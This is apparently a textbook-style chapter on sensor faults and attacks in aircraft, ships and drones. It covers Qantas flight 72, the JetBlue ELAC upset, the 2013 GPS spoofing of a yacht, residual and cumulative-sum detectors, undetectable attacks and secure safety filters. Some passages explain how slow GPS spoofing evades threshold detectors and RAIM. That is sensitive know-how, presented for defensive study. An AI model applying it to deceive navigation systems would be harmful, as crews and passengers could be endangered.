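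The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably been labelling values of one quantity as another. The evidence was clearest for the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound), where 88 per cent of the spikes corresponded to the altitude at the time. The match was weaker for the angle of attack, since some later spikes did not fit the altitude.

The unit sent these values marked as valid. Each message included a parity bit, a simple checksum, but the unit calculated it after mixing up the label and the value, so it matched the faulty message. As with the delivery drone's damp battery gauge, the data had integrity in the narrow sense, and cryptography would not have helped. The unit checked whether values were within a plausible range before the mix-up occurred, but a later check would also have accepted 50.6°, because the range for the angle of attack was −40° to +90°.

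The unit had built-in self-tests for almost every fault that its designers foresaw, but none for this one. It detected trouble in its inertial half, which measures the aircraft's motion, and marked that data as invalid, but the flight computers kept using data from its other half. *In-flight upset* (2009), an interim ATSB report, describes how engineers took the unit apart after the accident, shook it, heated and cooled it rapidly, and examined its components under high magnification. They also exposed a similar unit to radio interference at about 2.5 times the level in its design specification. Switching the original unit off and on again had cleared the fault, and none of these tests explained it.

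The same unit had behaved this way on the same aircraft in 2006, and a second unit did so on another Qantas A330 in December 2008. The aircraft did not pitch down either time. The ATSB thought a rare trigger had acted on a hardware weakness found in only a few units. It considered software bugs, interference and physical conditions such as vibration unlikely. The trigger might have been a high-energy particle striking a chip, but there was not enough evidence to tell.

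### A failure rate within the rules

Aviation regulators set the permitted rate of a dangerous failure according to how bad its consequences would be. Under the European guidance that applied to the A330, a failure was "catastrophic" if it could destroy the aircraft or kill people, and "hazardous" if, for example, it could seriously injure a relatively small proportion of those aboard. The hazardous class also allowed for a few deaths, so the two definitions overlap slightly. A catastrophic failure had to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and a hazardous one no more than once in 10 million.

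Airbus had foreseen an uncontrollable pitch-down caused by a false angle of attack and classed it as hazardous. The ATSB still agreed with this classification after the accident, mainly because the same fault would have little effect near the ground. Below 500 feet, stall protection acted only if the angle stayed high for 2 seconds, but the computers would reject a faulty unit after 1 second. The high-speed mechanism did not work at landing speeds. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude.

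By 2009, the A330 and its sister model, the A340, had flown more than 28 million hours with this one pitch-down. That rate, about 0.36 per 10 million hours, was within the design's limit. The sensor unit also met its reliability requirements, with three known failures of this type in over 128 million hours of operation.

A single event in 28 million hours is too little data to show that the rule was met. If the underlying rate was constant, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one event in 1.1 billion hours to one in 5 million, and the higher rate would break the rule. Only about 44 per cent of the fleet had this model of sensor unit at the end of 2008, so the rate for those aircraft was probably higher than the fleet average. Airbus had also set itself a stricter target of one event in a billion hours, and the observed rate was about 36 times that.

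Airbus had believed that it met that target because, in its safety assessment, it had found only one way for the failure to happen, with two units going wrong together. Multiplying two small probabilities gave a figure below one in a billion. The assessment covered spikes from a single unit, but not spikes 1.2 seconds apart, so the figure did not account for them. Airbus knew that spikes occurred but had seen very few on any one flight, and the sensor unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes as a way the unit might fail.

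The 1.2-second hold was a late fix. On a test flight in December 1991, the two right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the left. Airbus then redesigned the procedure and added the hold. The European regulator told the ATSB that a certifying authority would not usually look closely at this kind of change.

### JetBlue flight 1230

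On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) text reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site. The autopilot stayed on, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

The aircraft has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* reports that JetBlue told the US regulator that flight data pointed to ELAC 2, and that mechanics replaced it. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, gives preliminary US information that the pitch-down lasted 4 to 5 seconds and probably happened as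 control passed from one ELAC to the other. If so, the backup arrangement was involved in the upset, but this detail came from the first notification and the investigation may not confirm it.

Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines to act before the next flight. In its alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the company reported that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overstress the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same hardware was not affected, so the remedy was to restore the previous version, L103+. Airbus estimated the work would take three hours.

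The European Union Aviation Safety Agency made the change compulsory the same day through an emergency directive, *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025), and the US regulator issued a matching order. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. In Australia, Jetstar cancelled around 90 flights, according to ANSTO's *When solar radiation grounds our planes*. The 22 injuries were minor, but a structural failure in the air would be catastrophic, and catastrophic failures are permitted at only a hundredth of the rate for hazardous ones.

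In July 2026 the agency replaced the emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). It keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft but lets airlines install other approved ELACs as well as L103+.

### Solar flare, cosmic ray or software fault

A high-energy particle passing through a chip can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back, which engineers call a single-event upset. The chip is undamaged, but a number stored in it may be badly wrong. In the format the Qantas unit used, for example, flipping one bit would change an angle of 2.3° to 47.3°.

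Airbus reached this explanation by elimination. According to SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian solar research centre, Airbus engineers tried many scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all of them except a radiation upset. This is reasonable evidence, but elimination is only reliable if the list of possible causes is complete, and the A330's safety assessment went wrong because its list was incomplete.

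Space-weather researchers doubt the Sun's role in the incident. In *Expert comment* (2025), Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer of the University of Surrey called Airbus's reference to "intense" solar radiation puzzling, because radiation on the aircraft's route was normal that day. A large solar event briefly raised radiation at cruising altitude to almost ten times its usual level on 11 November, but that was twelve days after the flight. SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system a more plausible cause. In Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025), the physicist Matthew Owens similarly says that cosmic rays arrive all the time and can occasionally cause the same errors.

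If only a solar storm could trigger the fault, most flights would be safe and airlines could watch the space-weather forecast, but a cosmic ray could trigger it on any day. Solar storms also affect every computer on board at once. If upsets in two computers are independent and each becomes ten times as likely, the chance that both occur within the same short period rises a hundredfold. Safety calculations that multiply small probabilities need to allow for this.

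Neither account explains why L104 was worse than the version before it. Owens points out that a software update cannot change how particles interact with a chip, so the older software presumably keeps the resulting error from becoming serious, which makes the software at least as important as the particle. The NTSB refers to a concern, identified by Airbus, about "ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor, and does not mention radiation. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* dates the board's preliminary report to 29 January 2026. The board describes its investigation, ENG26LA004, as ongoing and has not given a probable cause.

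### Detection without a safe response

The Qantas computers detected the first spike in the bad data immediately, and the other two units were giving them the correct angle the whole time. The failure came 1.2 seconds later, when the computers used the suspect sensor again without checking it.

Airbus removed the hold when it redesigned the software, according to a notice on safety actions by the ATSB (2011). The new version checks whether each angle keeps jumping, and if one does, the computers reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. During the redesign, Airbus gave crews a simpler rule, which was to switch off both halves of any unit that reported a fault in its inertial half. This rule relied on a warning that the unit had been giving correctly all along. On the December 2008 flight, the unit sent false air data for only 24 seconds before its air data half was switched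 off.

Stall protection resembles runtime assurance, except that it overrides a pilot. On flight 72 the pilots were flying safely, and the protection endangered the aircraft. A monitor that can intervene needs data at least as reliable as the data used by the controller it overrides. To meet that requirement, the stall protection on flight 72 would have had to check the angle of attack against the third sensor before moving the elevators.

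### What a proof would have needed

Airbus had used some formal methods on the A330. Its engineers wrote the functional requirements in a graphical language with exact rules, which reduced the risk of errors in translating them into code. A proof that the code met its specification, like the one for seL4, would have succeeded but would not have prevented the pitch-down, because the computers behaved as the requirements specified.

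A proof about the requirements themselves could have been more useful. One of Airbus's requirements was that the aircraft should behave acceptably if one of the three angles ran away, meaning that it rose or fell steadily. The hold dealt with that case well. A broader requirement would cover any error in sensor 1, as long as the other two were right:

> G ( ( sensor 2 correct ∧ sensor 3 correct ) → | used − true | ≤ 3 )

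Here "used" is the angle the computers use, "true" is the real angle, and the vertical bars mean the size of the difference between them. The 3° tolerance is only an example. On flight 72 the difference reached about 24°, so the formula was false.

Testing was unlikely to reveal this. At 25 readings a second, a 1.2-second hold contains 30 readings. If each can be right or wrong, there are more than a billion possible sequences. A model checker does not have to try each sequence separately. In a simplified model, the state might consist of how long the hold has lasted (up to 30 steps) and how long sensor 1 has been wrong (up to 25). That gives fewer than a thousand combinations, which a computer can search almost instantly.

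But the result would have depended on how the analyst modelled a faulty sensor. If the modelled sensor could fail only once and then stay wrong, the formula would have passed. This is a natural way to model a fault, and the ATSB noted in 2011 that research projects on automated safety analysis had so far concentrated on permanent faults and paid less attention to intermittent faults or timing. If sensor 1 could instead give any reading at any moment, the model checker would have produced the two spikes as a counterexample, even if the analyst had never thought of them.

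The more permissive model seems clearly better in hindsight. In 1992 it might have looked unreasonable, because it includes many failure patterns that no engineer had seen, and somebody would have had to decide which counterexamples justified a redesign. An engineer who knew that spikes were rare could have dismissed this counterexample.

The JetBlue case would need a different addition to the model, because a particle strike, like a Rowhammer attack, breaks the usual assumption that the hardware works as described. To find out whether L104 tolerates such an error, an analyst would have to let bits change at arbitrary moments and check how far the elevators could move. Running the same analysis on L103+ would show whether the update had removed a protection. Airbus did not describe the flaw in its alert, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether this check would have found it.

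## A yacht steered by false satellite signals

The false angles on the Qantas flight came as spikes, and the flight computers detected the first one at once. Someone who falsifies data on purpose can instead change a reading so gradually that each new value looks reasonable. In June 2013, a team from the University of Texas at Austin did this to steer a 65-metre yacht, the White Rose of Drachs, off its course in the Mediterranean. The team was aboard by invitation and touched neither the helm nor the ship's computers.

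The team transmitted counterfeit GPS signals, a technique called spoofing. A spoofed receiver keeps working but calculates a false position, speed or time. Jamming drowns out the signals with noise, so the receiver cannot calculate a position. Outsiders cannot predict military GPS signals, but civil signals have a published format and no encryption or authentication.

### What the bridge displays showed

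The yacht was about 30 miles off the Italian coast, on its way from Monaco to Rhodes, according to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea*. Two graduate students on the upper deck used a briefcase-sized device to direct false signals at the ship's two GPS antennas. Once the receivers accepted these signals, they reported a position slightly to one side of the planned course. The crew saw the apparent deviation on the electronic chart and steered to correct it. Because the yacht had actually been on course, the correction took it off course to the other side.

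The team then let the offset grow. If the reported position is always 100 metres to the left of the true one, a crew that keeps the reported position on the planned track holds the ship 100 metres to the right of that track. The chart showed a straight course while the yacht's wake curved. No alarm sounded, although Todd Humphreys, who led the team, recalled that everyone could feel the ship turn.

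The figures come from Bhatti and Humphreys's 2017 paper, *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*. The false signals first moved the yacht sideways at 0.5 metres a second, or about one knot. When it was 200 metres from the line, the team raised the sideways speed to 2 metres a second, and at 700 metres they let the yacht continue on a parallel course. Throughout, the captain kept the reported position within 200 metres of the line. At the yacht's speed of about 15 knots, the first stage required a course change of less than 4 degrees.

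The captain and crew knew about the experiment, so it shows what the instruments revealed but not what an unsuspecting crew would do. The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which Bhatti and Humphreys discuss, is better evidence of how crews behave. In June 1995, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The GPS unit switched to estimating the position from the compass and the ship's speed, and nobody on the bridge noticed. The crew misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another. The ship drifted 31 kilometres off course and ran aground near Nantucket.

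Bridge systems now indicate a lost GPS signal more clearly, and a second GPS unit has become standard. Neither change would have helped on the White Rose, because the signal was never lost and both antennas received the same false signal.

### Why the deception resembled an ocean current

A ship's compass gives its heading and its speed log gives its speed through the water, but neither measures the movement of the water. Navigators use the two instruments for dead reckoning, adding the distance travelled to the last known position. They then compare the result with the GPS position and attribute the difference to current and wind. On the White Rose, this comparison was the crew's only measure of the current.

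The yacht's reported distance from the planned line was therefore the sum of four terms:

> y(t) = x₀ + s(t) + c·t + a(t)

Here y is the reported distance at time t, x₀ is the distance at the start, s is how far the yacht has moved sideways through the water, c is the speed of the current across the line, and a is the false offset. If there is no current and the false offset grows by 0.5 metres a second, then y = x₀ + s(t) + 0.5t. Genuine GPS signals and a current of 0.5 metres a second give the same y.

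The crew would steer the same way in both cases, moving the yacht through the water at 0.5 metres a second to cancel the apparent drift. This would keep the yacht on its line in a real current, but with false signals it takes the yacht another 30 metres off the line every minute.

A crew can also compare radar echoes from the coast with the chart, but this works only within about 20 kilometres of the coast, and the White Rose was well beyond that. Even within that range, tides, coarse charts and radar errors often make the echoes and the chart disagree, so many crews do not trust the comparison. The positions that nearby ships broadcast are not an independent check either, because those ships also use satellite navigation.

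### Residuals and thresholds

To detect false data automatically, a program predicts each reading and examines the residual. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, describe the most common test. For a single sensor it is:

> r = y − ŷ
>
> z = r² / σ²
>
> alarm if z > α

The reading is y, the prediction is ŷ, and the residual is r. The standard deviation σ is the typical size of the residual when nothing is wrong. Dividing by σ² puts the residual on a common scale, so a 10-metre error matters little if the sensor is usually 10 metres out, but a great deal if it is usually 1 metre out. With several sensors, r becomes a list of numbers and a matrix replaces σ², but the principle is the same.

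Random errors will sometimes push z above the threshold α even when there is no attack. A higher threshold makes these false alarms rarer but also lets larger errors go undetected.

Suppose a program checks a ship's sideways position once a minute, σ is 10 metres, and α is 16. The alarm sounds if a residual exceeds 40 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens by chance about once every 11 days. After each check, the program starts its next prediction from the position the GPS just reported.

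If the reported position jumps by 60 metres, z is 36 and the alarm sounds. If the reported position instead drifts by 5 metres a minute, each residual is 5 metres and z is 0.25. After two hours the ship is 600 metres off its line, and the chance that the alarm has sounded is about 3 per cent.

A cumulative sum is better at finding drift, because it adds up small errors in the same direction:

> S(new) = max( 0, S(old) + r/σ − 0.25 )
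>
> alarm if S ≥ 16

Random errors tend to cancel out, and subtracting the allowance of 0.25 at each check keeps bringing the sum back to zero. The drift adds 0.5 at each check, so the sum grows by 0.25 a minute. A second sum detects drift in the other direction. With independent random errors, the two sums together give a false alarm about once a fortnight. The table leaves out random errors.

| | Jump of 60 m | Drift of 5 m a minute |
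|---|---|---|
| Residual | 60 m once, then 0 | 5 m at every check |
| Normalised square (alarm above 16) | 36, alarm | 0.25, no alarm |
| Cumulative sum (alarm at 16) | 5.75, then falling, no alarm | 16 after 64 minutes, alarm |

The drift has taken the ship 320 metres off its line by the time the alarm sounds. A drift of 1 metre a minute is below the allowance and neither test will usually detect it, although it adds up to 480 metres in an eight-hour night.

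Currents also make a false drift harder to detect at sea. A good navigation program includes an estimate of the current in its predictions, so it would treat a steady false drift of 5 metres a minute as a current of that speed. The residuals would shrink towards zero, and the cumulative sum would barely grow. The programmer could leave the current out of the predictions, but then every real current would set off the alarm.

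### A detector for the yacht

What a navigator wants from a detector is easy to state in the notation used for the battery rule:

> G ( | reported − true | > L → alarm )

The alarm must be sounding whenever the reported position is wrong by more than a limit L. The ship's instruments are not enough to prove that this rule always holds, so Bhatti and Humphreys calculated the probability that an attack would break it. Navigation engineers call this probability integrity risk, using "integrity" in the broad sense.

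Their detector needs only GPS, the compass and the speed log, so it could run in the chart software that large ships already have. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements, and it includes a model of how currents vary. The residual has two parts, north–south and east–west. For two parts, the chance that random errors alone push the normalised square above a threshold λ is e^(−λ/2). If the tests are a time T apart and the designer accepts one false alarm in a time M, the threshold must satisfy:

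> e^(−λ/2) = T / M, so λ = 2 ln( M / T )

Bhatti and Humphreys accepted one false alarm a month. At that rate, the threshold is about 12.1 for tests every 100 minutes and about 18.5 for tests every 250 seconds. More frequent tests give more chances for false alarms, so each test has to be less sensitive.

The detector can raise an alarm only when it runs a test, so its reaction time varies. If the tests are too close together, the false position moves so little between them that the residual looks normal, but if they are too far apart, the attack may succeed before the next test. For a limit of 3 kilometres off course and false drifts between 0.1 and 1 metre a second, the best interval was about 100 minutes. A drift of 1 metre a second takes the ship 3 kilometres off course in 50 minutes, so about half of attacks at that speed would succeed before any test.

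Even with the best interval, an attack at the most damaging speed had a 67 per cent chance of exceeding the 3-kilometre limit without an alarm. For a limit of 200 metres, which might suit a harbour approach, the best interval was about 250 seconds and the chance was 90 per cent. The risk came close to zero only for limits of about 7 kilometres or more. These figures assume the ship is already under attack, so they are not the risk on an ordinary voyage.

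The researchers ran the detector on the yacht's recorded data after the experiment. It raised no alarm during the slow stage. During the fast stage, the result depended on the timing of the tests. With four of the five timings they tried, the alarm came before the yacht was 700 metres off its line. The data come from a single voyage, and the researchers had to assume a constant speed because the yacht's speed log was not working. But the result agrees with their calculations, and they doubt that any detector using the usual ship's instruments could reliably catch a subtle attack in time.

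### Faults and attackers

Residual tests come from fault detection, which engineers had been developing for four decades before the yacht experiment. Engineers usually model a fault as independent of the detector. For example, a damp gauge drifts at the same rate whatever the alarm threshold is. They can therefore estimate from experience how often errors of each size occur, and choose a threshold that catches most of the dangerous ones.

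An attacker can study the detector and choose errors it will miss. An attacker who knew the A330's procedure could have timed the two spikes to defeat it on every flight. Multiplying small probabilities to show that a failure is rare is meaningless for events that somebody plans.

Hashemi and colleagues analyse two forms of planned error. In a zero-alarm attack, the normalised square never exceeds the threshold. In the example above, this would allow a false drift of 40 metres a minute, or 2.4 kilometres an hour. The absence of the usual false alarms could reveal the attack, but if they come only once in 11 days, nobody would notice they had stopped for weeks. In a hidden attack, the attacker sets off alarms exactly as often as random errors would.

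In the example, adding the cumulative sum as a second test would detect the 40-metre-a-minute drift after five checks, so the attacker could use only much slower drifts. The second test is useful even if it cannot stop every attack, because it limits how much damage an attacker can do in a given time.

Both attacks assume an attacker who knows the system perfectly and can read and change every sensor. Hashemi and colleagues compare this assumption to designing a building for a thousand-year earthquake. It is a sensible basis for design, but the yacht team needed far less knowledge and still evaded the detector during the slow stage.

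### Attacks that no detector can find

Some attacks would escape even a perfect test. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, call an attack undetectable if the readings during it are the same as those the system could produce in normal operation from some other starting condition. In symbols:

> y( x₁, u, t ) = y( x₂, 0, t ) at every time t

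The left side is the series of readings from a system that starts in state x₁ under attack u, and the right side is the series from a system that starts in state x₂ with no attack. Every detector that relies on these readings must give the same result in both cases, so it either misses the attack or raises a false alarm in normal operation.

In the simple yacht example, x₁ has no current, x₂ has a current of 0.5 metres a second, and u is a false offset growing at the same rate. Real currents fluctuate, so a perfectly steady drift eventually looks odd, which is why Bhatti and Humphreys' detector had some chance of success. But fluctuations also help an attacker. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that noise never makes an undetectable attack detectable, and that it lets additional attacks pass as noise.

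Their theorems, which apply to linear models, also show which improvements are worth making. A detector that compares readings only with others taken at the same moment is much easier to deceive than one that also checks how they change over time. Adding a secret test signal does not help in the worst case. A captain might make an unannounced turn to see whether the GPS position follows, but if the false position is always the true one plus an offset, the turn will appear on the chart as expected. Test signals can still expose a cruder attacker, such as one who replays old recordings.

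If an attack cannot be detected from the existing data, a cleverer program that uses the same data will not help. A new measurement, such as a radar bearing on a headland, can help if it would be different with and without the attack.

### Checks inside the receiver

Many GPS receivers run a consistency check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver measures its distance from each satellite by timing the signal, and it needs four distances to calculate its position and correct its clock. With five or more, it can check whether a single position fits all of them. If one satellite's clock fails and makes the measured distance 300 metres too long, no position fits well, and the large residuals reveal the fault.

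RAIM works because a fault usually affects one satellite while the others remain correct. Psiaki, O'Hanlon and colleagues explain in *GNSS Lies, GNSS Truth* that a capable spoofer changes all the distances together so that they agree on the same false position. The residuals stay small, so RAIM detects no fault. RAIM checks only that the signals are consistent with each other, so passing the check is not evidence that any of them came from a satellite.

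Psiaki and colleagues therefore added a measurement, in which their detector compares the phase of each signal's radio wave at two antennas, 14 centimetres apart in the prototype. Genuine signals arrive from satellites all over the sky, so the phase difference between the antennas varies from satellite to satellite. False signals typically come from a single transmitter, which gives them all the same phase difference.

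They tested the prototype aboard the White Rose, where it ran about once a second and detected live attacks. In the most extreme test, the false signals moved the yacht's reported position from the Adriatic to the coast of Libya in 50 minutes, on a route that passed up to 23 kilometres below the Earth's surface. The crew would have noticed this without a detector. However, the method does not depend on predicting the ship's movement, so an attacker gains nothing by moving the false position slowly. The method assumes that the false signals all come from the same direction.

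### Interference with aircraft and ships in 2025 and 2026

When Bhatti and Humphreys wrote, they knew of no confirmed case of malicious GPS spoofing. Spoofing is now common. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) analyses position reports from more than 367,000 vessels and identifies 31 places with persistent anomalies, at least 22 of which show strong evidence of spoofing.

The airline association IATA collects flight data from more than 300 operators. Its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives a provisional figure of 57.1 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, compared with 56.1 in 2024 and 28.1 in 2021. These figures include losses from any cause. IATA was still developing a measure of spoofing.

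About 900 flights a day experience GPS interference, according to a researcher interviewed in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026). False positions can set off a terrain warning to pull up when the aircraft is at a safe height. The president of the international pilots' federation told Hunt that such warnings are becoming normal and that pilots may stop trusting the system. Some pilots already switch the warnings off, so they would get no warning if they were flying toward a mountain.

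The European aviation regulator listed 43 affected regions, from Helsinki to Mogadishu, for the week to 25 November 2026 (EASA, 2026). One sign of spoofing in its data is an aircraft whose successive positions imply an impossible speed. This test detects sudden jumps in position, but it would have missed the yacht's slow drift. If anyone is deceiving aircraft gradually, these statistics probably do not show it.

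Most of the interference does not seem to be aimed at airliners. IATA considers armed forces the largest source of deliberate interference that seriously affects civil aviation, and Aviation Week's *Spoofing* describes airliners receiving signals meant for military aircraft and drones. The results are often crude, as with the aircraft described in *Observations of Spoofing* (2026) that appear to circle the Russian city of Smolensk. Such signals are in some ways more like a fault than an attack for an airliner's detectors, because nobody has adapted them to stay below a detection threshold.

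The effects of interference can last long after an aircraft has left the affected area. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. An airliner flies about 450 kilometres in 30 minutes. EASA asks airlines to report aircraft whose satellite navigation does not return within a reasonable time.

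When satellite navigation interference affects aircraft over the North Atlantic, it has usually occurred before they get there. ICAO's *NAT actions on GNSS RFI* reports that Canada found signs of interference on 803 flights in its oceanic airspace between January and June 2025, about four a day and 34 per cent fewer than in the previous six months. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operators, describes controllers questioning a westbound crew about their navigation because they had come from Abu Dhabi. The controllers wanted to know whether false GPS data had "contaminated" the aircraft's systems before it crossed the ocean.

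The damage probably lasts partly because airliners combine GPS with inertial navigation, which estimates position from the aircraft's accelerations and rotations. If the computers have corrected the inertial position to match false GPS data, the error can remain after the genuine signals return.

### Recovering the true state

A crew that detects a false position still needs to find the true one. Airline pilots can use radio beacons or ask a controller. An autonomous vehicle may have to work out its true state from sensors, some of which are giving false readings.

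Suppose an attacker can corrupt at most s sensors and the vehicle does not know which. Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, gives the standard condition for recovering the true state, which is that the system must remain observable after any 2s sensors are removed. That is, the remaining sensors' readings over a period, combined with the commands the vehicle has carried out, must be enough to determine its state.

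Suppose a drone has two position sensors, one of which may be corrupted, so s is 1. Sensor A puts the drone 2 metres east of its starting point and sensor B puts it 5.5 metres east. The mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor is corrupted. The condition fails because removing two sensors leaves none. With a third position sensor, the condition holds, because removing any two leaves one, which is enough to determine the position. If the third sensor's reading matches A's, B must be the corrupted one.

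The number is 2s because two explanations of the readings can involve different sets of wrong sensors. Suppose two states both fit the data, each requiring at most s sensors to be wrong. Removing every sensor that is wrong under either state removes at most 2s sensors, and the remaining readings fit both states. If the system is still observable, those readings allow only one state, so the two states must be the same.

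Pasqualetti and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers attacks on the machinery itself. An attacker who controls k parts of the system can avoid identification exactly when some attack on at most 2k parts is undetectable. Identifying the corrupted parts is therefore harder than detecting that something is wrong.

Counting sensors is not enough to check the condition. If the drone's third sensor measures speed, removing both position sensors leaves the drone unable to determine its position. Two position sensors that disagree by a constant 3.5 metres also imply the same speed, so the speed sensor cannot help identify which one is wrong.

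The value of s also depends on which sensors can go wrong together. The yacht's two antennas received the same false signals, and a third would have received them too, so all three would have given the same wrong position. An aircraft would need at least five sensors to tolerate two going wrong together, as two did on Airbus's test flight of 1991. An independent source of information, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, may be more useful than several additional GPS receivers.

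### Acting safely when the position is uncertain

A vehicle that cannot recover its exact state may still be able to act safely. If the system remains observable after any s sensors are removed (instead of 2s), the readings narrow the state to a short list that includes the true one. For the drone with two sensors, the list is 2 metres and 5.5 metres.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, combine this list with a safety filter, a program that changes a command only as far as necessary to keep the vehicle within its limits. The program treats each possible group of s sensors in turn as corrupted and looks for a state that explains the remaining readings to within a known limit on sensor noise. It discards any group for which no such state exists. It then chooses the command closest to the original that is safe for every state left on the list.

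For a drone that must stay within 6 metres of its starting point, the rule at the eastern edge has this form:

> h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now), for every plausible state

The margin h is the distance to the edge, and γ is the fraction of the margin that the drone may use up in one step. Suppose γ is 0.1, each step lasts 0.05 seconds, and the drone reaches the commanded speed immediately. At 2 metres the margin is 4 metres, so the drone may move 0.4 metres in a step, or 8 metres a second. At 5.5 metres the margin is half a metre, which allows only 1 metre a second. The filter applies the lower limit, so the drone stays inside the boundary whichever sensor is correct, although it flies more slowly than necessary if it is really at 2 metres.

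Tan and colleagues tested the method on a small quadcopter flying around a square 6 metres across. The program had two copies of each position and velocity reading, and the researchers falsified one of them by fixing it at a constant value, multiplying it by 0.25 or shifting it by 1.5 metres. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square in all three cases. After the researchers switched on the new filter, the drone returned to the square and stayed there.

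The accompanying theorem guarantees safety only if a safe command always exists, which Tan and colleagues admit is hard to verify. If one sensor showed the drone half a metre beyond the eastern edge and the other showed it half a metre beyond the western edge, the filter would have to order it to fly west and east at once. In the experiments, the drone was programmed to stop in such cases. That is reasonable for a quadcopter, which can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft that stopped in mid-air would fall.

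The experiment was also easier than a real attack because the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first, so the two never disagreed by accident. The researchers also changed the numbers in software instead of transmitting false signals. The theorem covers this drone only if at most one of its eight readings is false. A transmitter like the one on the yacht could falsify both copies of the position at once, so the drone's true position would be missing from the list.

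## A fighter jet that takes over to avoid the ground

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a working example of runtime assurance. Unlike the quadcopter's safety filter, which could adjust any command at any time, Auto GCAS leaves the pilot's commands alone until a crash is almost unavoidable, then flies the aircraft itself for a few seconds.

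In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at more than 8 g (eight times the force of gravity). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. At about the third call, the jet's computers rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor told Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, that he learned only after landing, from the cockpit recording, whether the student had woken up or the system had acted.

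### What the computers predict

Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain. It continually calculates the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with the height of the ground ahead, plus a buffer. According to Edwards AFB, the California base where the Air Force tested the system, the recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile.

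A steep dive does not trigger the system by itself, because the system predicts whether the jet can still recover. A pilot can point the jet straight at a hillside, and the system will not take over as long as a pull-up would still clear the hill.

The F-16 always recovers the same way. It rolls until the wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g until it is clear of the terrain, when the pilot regains control. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre, start one by hand, or switch the system off. Using a single manoeuvre let engineers test it thoroughly in advance. The manoeuvre also matches what pilots learn in training, which Hobbs and colleagues consider one reason pilots came to trust it.

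### Why preventing collisions comes third

The designers ranked their requirements. The system must do no harm, it must not interfere, and it must prevent collisions, in that order.

Under "do no harm", the recovery must not throw the jet out of control or exceed what the airframe and the pilot can withstand. It must not start during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessive angle of attack, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Under "do not interfere", pilots must be free to fly low, attack ground targets, fly in close formation and land.

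Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to getting the system accepted, although it looks odd for a system meant to prevent collisions. In a study of the system's introduction, one pilot thought that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. That is only one pilot's opinion, but the concern is reasonable because the system can't prevent collisions when it is off.

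The ranking also means the system has to act late. Starting every recovery a few seconds earlier would leave more room for error, but it would interrupt pilots who were diving on purpose and knew where the ground was. To avoid this, the system has to wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

Researchers measured that point in 1995. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the timing and their anxiety. The engineers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds of "time available", meaning the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. A fly-up that starts with less than 1.5 seconds available does not count as a nuisance. Pilots who need to fly very low can select a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection.

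### The height needed to pull up

A simplified calculation shows how little room this leaves. Suppose a jet is diving at angle θ and speed v, and needs t seconds to react and roll level before it pulls up at n g. The height it needs is:

> height = v · t · sin θ + r · ( 1 − cos θ ), with r = v² / ( ( n − 1 ) · g )

The first term is the height lost during the delay. The second is the height lost while the jet follows a circular arc of radius r back to level flight. The formula uses n − 1 because about 1 g of the pull supports the aircraft's weight, and only the rest bends its path upwards.

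A jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second loses 100 metres of height during a one-second delay. It loses another 137 metres as it pulls up at 5 g, along an arc with a radius of about 1,020 metres. The jet therefore needs about 240 metres to recover from the dive. The table repeats the calculation for other dive angles and adds the height the jet loses in 1.5 seconds.

| Dive angle | Height needed to recover | Height lost in 1.5 seconds |
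|---|---|---|
| 5° | 21 m | 26 m |
| 30° | 237 m | 150 m |
| 60° | 683 m | 260 m |

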